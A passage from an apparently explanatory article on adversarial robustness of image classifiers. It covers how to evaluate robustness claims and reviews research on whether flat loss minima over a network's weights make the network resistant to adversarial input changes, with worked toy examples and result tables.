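SORA and N-FGSM are about equally robust on CIFAR-10, with 48.64% and 48.73% accuracy under ten-step PGD. On PathMNIST, a set of bowel tissue images, SORA reaches 35.54% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM only 1.90%. The PathMNIST comparison favours SORA because its creators used that dataset to choose two of its settings, while N-FGSM kept its recommended settings. With a shorter step, N-FGSM reached 37.08% on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD, compared with 45.56% for SORA, but fell to 39.84% on CIFAR-10. A remedy that works on one dataset may therefore need retuning for another.

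### What should accompany a plot

One image is too small a sample to show that the loss surface is smooth around most images. If the surface is jagged around a share q of all images, the chance that n randomly chosen plots all look smooth is (1 − q)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, one smooth plot can't rule out a jagged surface around as many as 95% of images, and 30 smooth plots can't rule out a share of about 9%. Averaging a measurement over hundreds of images is more practical than drawing hundreds of plots.

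The plot should also show what its axes are, how far it extends and what range of losses it covers. At least one axis should follow the direction of an attack, and the plot should reach the edge of the perturbation budget. Marking the decision boundary also helps, because rescaling the logits doesn't move it. The two-input classifier's boundary would appear in the same place with either set of weights.

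Even a careful plot covers only a plane, so we also need attacks that search the other dimensions, including PGD with many steps, several step sizes and many random starts. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of images, accuracy under either one alone is 60%, but if they succeed on entirely different images, the true robust accuracy is at most 20%.

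Attacks that don't use gradients can succeed even where the loss is flat or changes in steps. An attacker who tried larger and larger changes to the rescaled classifier's input and checked only the predicted class would still find the flip at 0.5. But these attacks can also overestimate robustness. SPSA, one such attack, left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, when its true accuracy under attack was at most 5.0%.

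The most demanding check is an adaptive attack, which someone designs after the defence is complete, knowing exactly how it works. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because a network isn't more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

These attacks can only lower the estimate of robust accuracy. A certified bound gives a minimum by proving that no change within the budget can flip the answer. For the two-input classifier, the formula for the budget that flips the answer gives such a bound. It is 2/4 = 0.5 for the original weights and 20/40 = 0.5 for the larger ones, so rescaling doesn't change it. Deep networks are much harder to certify. In 2018, Mosbach and colleagues noted that the proven accuracy was usually too low to be useful unless the network had been trained to raise it, and that the methods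 didn't yet scale to ImageNet.

In 2025 and 2026, accuracy under AutoAttack is a common standard for image classifiers, both on the RobustBench leaderboard and in papers such as *SORA*. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, which makes it a much better test for gradient masking than PGD alone. *SORA* also reports many supporting experiments under ten-step PGD, which can give considerably higher accuracy. On PathMNIST, *SORA*'s method scores about 10 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack.

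AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't replace an attack adapted to the defence. This matters less for *SORA*, which changes only how the network trains and adds nothing at test time for an attacker to work around. Testing a defence that filters its inputs at random, as *DRIFT* does, requires an attack designed for those filters.

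## Does a flat minimum over the weights make a network robust to changed inputs?

A flat minimum over the weights makes a network robust only to small changes to each input, and the kind of flatness matters a great deal. An attacker changes the input and not the weights, but a change to the input can affect the output in the same way as a change to the weights. A loss that hardly rises when the weights change may therefore also hardly rise when the input changes, which is why papers on robustness often treat a flat minimum as a good sign.

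### Swapping an input change for a weight change

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) give the simplest version of the argument in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. A linear model computes the score w · x. Changing the input by δ adds w · δ to the score, and changing the weights by Δ adds Δ · x. If these two amounts are equal, the output and the loss are the same, so an attack on the input has the same effect as a change to the weights.

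In the two-input classifier from the first section, with weights (3, −1) and input (1, 1), a sign step of 0.5 lowers the score from 2 to 0. With the original input, changing the weights by (−1, −1), to (2, −2), also lowers the score to 0, and this change has a length of 1.41. If the loss on this example stayed low at all weights within that distance of (3, −1), the attack would fail.

Yoo and Yoon (2025) extend the exchange to nonlinear networks in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. They prove that any input change of length up to γ has a matching weight change of length at most

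γ · (strongest response to the input) / (weakest response to the weights)

where a "response" is a singular value of the matrix of the outputs' slopes, and the ratio is the largest found for any example. The two-input classifier has only one output, so its responses are the lengths of w and x, and the ratio is 3.16/1.41 = 2.24. The sign step has a Euclidean length of 0.71, which gives a limit of 1.58, and the weight change of 1.41 is within it.

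Therefore, if the loss is low throughout the larger region of weights, it is also low for every input change up to γ. But the proof uses a Taylor expansion, so it is most reliable for small changes. The region also has to be large if the output responds strongly to the input, as it does in a fragile network.

### What the exchange leaves out

The exchange works for one example at a time, while the weight loss landscape shows the average loss over all of them. Suppose we add the second training example from the first section, (−1, 1) with label −1. The weight change (−1, −1) doesn't affect its score, so the average loss rises by half as much as the loss on the first example. With 50,000 training images, a weight change that makes the network misclassify one image may barely change the average loss. An attacker picks a separate input change for each image, which amounts to 50,000 different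 weight changes.

The effect of a weight change also depends on its direction. Take the linear score with 3,072 weights of size 0.1 and every input value equal to 0.5. A sign step of one grey level changes the score by 1.2. The shortest weight change with the same effect has length 0.043, less than 1% of the length of the weight vector. A random weight change of that length typically alters the score by only 0.02. A minimum can therefore look flat along random directions and still be sharp in the direction that corresponds to an attack.

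Nonlinearity causes a further problem. In a deep network, the last layer computes the class scores from features, the numbers that the layer before it produces. The exchange works between these features and the last layer's weights, but the features themselves depend on the input in a nonlinear way. Suppose there is a single feature,

φ(x) = 1 − 100 · max(0, x − 1.01)

The feature is 1 at x = 1 and −3 at x = 1.05. If the feature were x itself, raising the input by 5% would have the same effect as raising the weight by 5%. Here it has the same effect as multiplying the weight by −3, a change of 400%. The attack would still succeed even if the loss were flat for every weight change up to 100%.

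(We could make the exchange in the first layer instead, which acts on the input before any nonlinearity. This works if the layer is fully connected. Most image classifiers in these experiments start with a convolutional layer, which reuses the same small filters all over the image, so a change to the filters usually can't reproduce an arbitrary change to the pixels.)

### Two losses over the same weights

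Papers that report a flat minimum don't all measure the same surface. The ordinary loss is the average over unaltered examples. The adversarial loss is the average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each one:

L_ε(θ) = (1/N) · [max ℓ(x₁ + δ₁, y₁; θ) + … + max ℓ(x_N + δ_N, y_N; θ)]

where each maximum is over changes within the budget ε. Both losses are functions of the weights, so each has its own weight loss landscape, and a minimum of one need not be a minimum of the other.

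*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) found no clear relation between robustness and the flatness of the ordinary loss over the weights. The study compared two ResNets with the same architecture, one trained normally and the other adversarially. Both classified about 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but under attacks of up to 8 grey levels, accuracy was 0.0% for the normally trained network and 44.71% for the adversarially trained one. When the loss was plotted over the weights, both networks had wide, flat minima with no obvious difference between them. When it was plotted over the inputs, the image lay in a small, deep hollow for the normally trained network and in a wide, flat area for the robust one.

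This comparison shows that a network whose ordinary loss looks flat over the weights can get every attacked image wrong. It doesn't rule out a relation between flatness and robustness, because it compares only one pair of networks by eye, and two-dimensional slices can easily miss the sharpest directions.

The adversarial loss is harder to plot, because the worst change to an image depends on the weights. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), which trains networks on softened labels, illustrates the usual procedure. It moves the weights along a random filter-normalised direction, runs a new ten-step PGD attack against the network at each point, and averages the loss over the test set. Reusing the attacks made against the original weights would underestimate the adversarial loss elsewhere. In the plots, the network trained on softened labels has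 a flatter curve than one trained with standard adversarial training, but also a higher loss on average. Flatness measures only how much the loss changes as the weights move, so comparing the networks also requires the height of each curve.

### Flat minima of the adversarial loss

The best evidence for a link between flatness and robustness concerns this adversarial loss. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how much this loss rises when the weights change, both on average and in the worst case. Their measures don't depend on the scale of the weights, which avoids the rescaling problem. Variants of adversarial training that produced more robust networks also tended to reach flatter minima. Within a training run, the minimum became much sharper during robust overfitting, so stopping early gave a flatter one.

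These are correlations, and some other feature of a better training method could cause both the flatness and the robustness. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) gives more direct evidence because it deliberately flattens the loss surface. Each training step uses adversarially changed images and moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss. It then updates the weights to keep the loss low despite both changes. Many images share the same weight change, but each has its own input change, so the two protect against different things.

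The paper distinguishes a network's robustness on its training images from its robustness on new ones. A flatter minimum reduces the difference between the two, called the robust generalisation gap. A smaller gap makes the network robust on new images only if its robustness on the training images is already high. Among the methods compared, adversarial training with early stopping gave the flattest minimum and the smallest gap, but not the highest robustness on test images, because the network had learned less from the training images. A network that always gives the same answer would be useless, even though it would have no gap and a perfectly flat landscape for small weight changes.

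A useless network of this kind can be the best available solution. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) illustrate how the attacker's budget ε, the most by which the input can be changed, affects the loss surface. Their example is a model with one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)). The attacker raises x by ε when θ is positive and lowers it by ε when θ is negative, so the slope of the adversarial loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 at θ = 0. For ε = 0.6, it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. For ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, which makes θ = 0 a minimum, where the model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough budget always has this effect for linear classifiers.

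In an experiment on 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, larger attack budgets led to sharper minima. The 20 largest curvatures of the adversarial loss grew consistently as the budget rose from 0 to 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. When the weights were moved a short way in opposite directions along a random line, attacks on the two resulting networks were very similar and the error under attack didn't change. Along the most curved direction, the attacks differed greatly and the error rose sharply. These changes in the attack help explain why the loss surface is so rough.

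At first sight, this contradicts Stutz and colleagues, since training with a larger budget is meant to produce a more robust network and here it gives a sharper minimum. But Liu and colleagues compared different budgets, and each network's curvature belongs to a different loss. Stutz and colleagues compared training methods. A harder task can have sharper minima in general while the flatter minima within that task are still the better ones. (The curvatures in the ResNet experiment also depend on the scale of the weights, so part of the increase could come from that.)

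Because of this roughness, networks trained with a large budget were slow to leave their random starting weights, and their weights were still fluctuating at the end of training. Raising the budget gradually at the start helped a little. For the ResNet, it increased accuracy from 42.7% to 44.3% under 100 steps of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

### Sharper minima that are more robust

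In a later experiment, Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025) found the expected relation under weak attacks but not under strong ones (*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*). They divided the training images among 16 agents. In the decentralised methods, each agent trained its own copy of the network and regularly averaged its weights with its neighbours'. In the centralised method, all the agents updated one shared network, which is the same as ordinary training with a very large batch.

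The differences between the agents' copies act as extra noise, and Cao and colleagues prove that this noise helps the decentralised methods to escape from sharp minima, as long as the perturbation budget is small. They then plotted the adversarial loss along several random filter-normalised directions and averaged the curves. The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were:

| Budget | Decentralised minima, compared with centralised | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
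|---|---|---|
| 128/255, Euclidean norm | flatter | higher |
| 3/255, max norm | flatter | higher |
| 8/255, max norm | not reliably flatter, in some cases clearly sharper | higher |

At the largest budget, the centralised method also had a noticeably higher training error, even though it had found a flatter part of the loss surface in some cases. This agrees with the weight perturbation paper's condition that flatness helps only if the network has learned to resist attacks on its training images. The centralised method's poor training may be specific to very large batches, and both methods produced less robust networks than training with the usual small batches.

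### Flattening the ordinary loss

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) flattens the ordinary loss by moving the weights uphill during training, and it never changes the images. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) report in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that SAM makes networks more robust than standard training does, without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. If so, the adversarial loss is not the only loss that matters for robustness. They suggest using SAM in some circumstances as a substitute for adversarial training that needs less computation.

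The budgets in these tests can be very small. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) also finds a notable improvement in robustness from SAM alone, using a Euclidean budget of 32/255. The usual max-norm budget allows every value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 8 grey levels. That change has about 14 times the Euclidean length, so a network that resists the smaller change may have no resistance to the larger one.

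The two-input classifier suggests why SAM should help less than adversarial training. On a single example, moving the weights by ρ in the worst direction lowers the score by ρ times the length of the input. Moving the input by ε in the worst direction lowers it by ε times the length of the weights. With ρ = ε = 0.1, the score of 2 falls by 0.14 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. If we multiply the weights by 10, the score rises to 20. The weight change still lowers it by only 0.14, but the input change now lowers it by 3.2, the same share as before. Training with SAM can therefore reduce the share of the score lost to a fixed weight change by making the weights larger. Adversarial training can't reduce the share lost to an attacker's input change this way.

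It isn't clear that SAM's benefits come from flatness. In the experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues, SAM often led to sharper minima of the ordinary loss, yet the resulting networks were often more robust to corrupted images. The images were corrupted by changes such as noise, poor contrast and JPEG compression rather than by adversarial attacks, so these results show only that a network at a sharp minimum can have one kind of robustness.

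Sharpness can also reflect how hard the problem is, as one of their smaller experiments shows. They trained a small network to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one, then repeated this with the circles progressively closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but as the gap narrowed, the points lay closer to the decision boundary and the minima became sharper. A flatter minimum whose decision boundary did not fit the narrow gap would have misclassified points.

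### What relative sharpness measures

Walter and colleagues wanted to know exactly how much protection flatness gives. They used a measure called relative sharpness, which multiplies the total curvature over the last layer's weights by the squared length of those weights. For the usual classification loss, they showed that on a single example it equals

κ = ‖w‖² · [ŷ₁(1 − ŷ₁) + … + ŷ_k(1 − ŷ_k)] · [φ₁² + … + φ_m²]

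where w contains the last layer's weights, ŷ₁ to ŷ_k are the probabilities that the network gives to the k classes, and φ₁ to φ_m are the features.

The usual rescaling, such as doubling the last layer's weights and halving the features, leaves κ unchanged because the weights and features appear together. The middle part depends on the network's confidence. With ten classes, it is 0.9 if all are equally likely, 0.5 if two classes have probability 0.5 each, and about 0.002 if one class has probability 0.999.

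The formula for relative sharpness doesn't include the correct label, so a network that is 99.9% sure of a wrong answer has the same relative sharpness as one that is 99.9% sure of the right answer, if the weights and features are equally large in both networks.

### How far flatness protects an input

Walter and colleagues connect relative sharpness to attacks through the exchange between features and last-layer weights. Let L be the largest factor by which the earlier layers can stretch a distance, and r the smallest length of the feature vector. The argument has four steps.

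1. An input change of length δ moves the features by at most Lδ.
2. Relative to the length of the feature vector, this is a change of at most Lδ/r.
3. A change to the last layer's weights of the same relative size can produce the same scores.
4. A Taylor expansion over those weights limits how much the loss can rise.

At a minimum where the slope over the last layer's weights is zero, the result is

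rise in loss ≤ (L²δ²/2r²) · κ + (L⁶δ³/24r³) · km

where km is the number of weights in the last layer. A lower relative sharpness reduces the first term but not the second. Even if κ is zero, the loss could still rise, so flatness can guarantee safety only up to a fixed distance.

That distance may be tiny. Suppose there are 10 classes and 512 features, r = 1, and inputs are scaled to a length of at most 1, as the proof requires. If κ is zero and we allow the loss to rise by 1, the guarantee holds up to δ = 0.17 for L = 1, but only up to 0.0017 for L = 10. For comparison, changing every value of a mid-grey image by 8 grey levels moves it by 6% of its length, or 0.06 on this scale. The formula shows how the protection depends on κ and how quickly it disappears when the earlier layers stretch distances, but Walter and colleagues don't offer it as a practical guarantee.

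The assumption that the slope is zero also matters. For the two-input classifier at (1, 1), a sign step of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.57. The slope over the weights accounts for up to 0.27 of this and the curvature for up to 0.26, so leaving out the slope would miss about half the rise. Leaving it out is reasonable for an image that the network fits almost perfectly, but not for one that it classifies wrongly or with low confidence.

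### Scaling the last layer

Walter and colleagues tested the theory by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor s between 0.25 and 50, without further training. Their main results are for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. A larger s makes the network more confident. For images it already classifies confidently, this lowers the relative sharpness, because ŷ(1 − ŷ) shrinks much faster than ‖w‖² grows.

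They followed a weak attack that moved each image in steps of 0.001, up to a Euclidean distance of 0.025. The loss rose less as s increased, and at the largest values it hardly rose for most images. With s = 50, the loss for one example stayed nearly constant for most of the path and then suddenly rose steeply. They call the flat stretch before the steep rise a basin.

The experiment confirms that the loss behaves as the theory predicts, but scaling the network doesn't make it harder to fool. Every input still gets the same answer, as in the two-input classifier, where making the weights ten times larger reduces κ from 2.1 to 0.000004. The scaled network is more robust as Walter and colleagues define robustness, by how much the loss rises, but its robustness is unchanged under the definition based on changed answers.

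Their comparison between images is more informative because it leaves the network unscaled. Images with lower relative sharpness had wider basins around them. Flatness at an image therefore gives some information about its immediate surroundings, but the basins were too narrow to stop stronger attacks from changing the network's answer.

### Flat ground where the network is wrong

Walter and colleagues then measured relative sharpness along a stronger attack, ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. The sharpness increased quickly, peaked around the decision boundary and fell to almost zero, while the loss rose and stayed high. The attack had moved the images into a flat region, which the researchers call the Uncanny Valley, where the network was confidently wrong.

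The two-input classifier shows why this happens. The table lists sign steps of increasing size from the input (1, 1), which has the label +1. The last step is very large relative to this input, but in a deep network, a small change to the input can change the scores by as much as this step does.

| Sign step | Score | Probability of the correct answer | Loss | Loss added per unit fall in score | Relative sharpness |
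|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 6.25 |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 | 4.20 |
| 2 | −6 | 0.2% | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −10 | 0.005% | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The relative sharpness is highest near the decision boundary, where the classifier is least certain. Past the boundary, the classifier becomes more certain of the wrong answer, and the relative sharpness falls below its starting value even though the loss is very high. An attack that keeps raising the loss will end up in such a region, because the loss is highest where the classifier is most confident in a wrong answer.

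For the correct label, these regions are flat only in the sense that the loss has almost no curvature. The fifth column shows that the loss still changes steadily with the score. Walter and colleagues describe the gradients there as nearly vanishing, but this is true only if we compute the loss for the label that the network predicts. Someone without the correct label would have to compute it that way. They would see a low loss, a small slope and little curvature, and could not tell from these numbers that the answer was wrong.

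The same pattern appeared in four types of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The theory covers networks built from linear and convolutional layers, batch normalisation and ReLU, where the exact curvature of every earlier layer comes from the last one. It doesn't extend to transformers, because their attention layers add curvature. Exact curvature also doesn't capture most of the bending in a ReLU network, so the last layer doesn't fully describe the loss surface even for the networks the theory covers.

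### Fine-tuning vision-language models

In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to larger models and to transformers. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to classify ImageNet photographs. Their method, GRACE, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. During training it disturbs the added weights, with more complex disturbances in layers where the loss curves more. It also penalises differences between the features of an ordinary image, an attacked image and an image processed with disturbed weights.

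The table compares GRACE with ordinary fine-tuning and two other methods. WiSE-FT stays close to the original weights, and TeCoA fine-tunes on adversarial examples. The attack is a gradient-based attack from AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. The last column gives the largest curvature over the weights as a share of its value after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | No attack | Under attack | Relative curvature |
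|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.86% | 0.00% | 1.00 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.20% | 0.00% | 0.94 |
| TeCoA | 52.54% | 24.40% | 0.51 |
| GRACE | 74.21% | 25.44% | 0.46 |

The two robust models have about half the curvature of the others, which Chopra and colleagues take as evidence that sharp minima make a model vulnerable. But only the robust models were also trained on attacked images, so any difference between the pairs could come from that training rather than from flatness. GRACE's weight disturbance doesn't isolate flatness either, because the method searches for the worst input changes in the same step. Adding this step to plain fine-tuning raised Chopra and colleagues' average adversarial score from 8.2% to 17.2%, and varying its complexity by layer raised it further, to 22.2%. That average also includes accuracy on difficult but unattacked photographs, so it overstates how well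 the weaker models withstand attacks.

GRACE is almost 22 percentage points more accurate than TeCoA on unaltered images, but only one point more accurate under attack. Another adversarial method, PMG-AFT, does slightly better than both under attack, at 26.80%. Disturbing the weights may have helped the model keep its ordinary accuracy while it learned to resist attacks, but training only a small set of added weights may also have helped. Applying that restriction to TeCoA raised its accuracy on unaltered images to 60.0%, with no explicit attempt to flatten the minimum.
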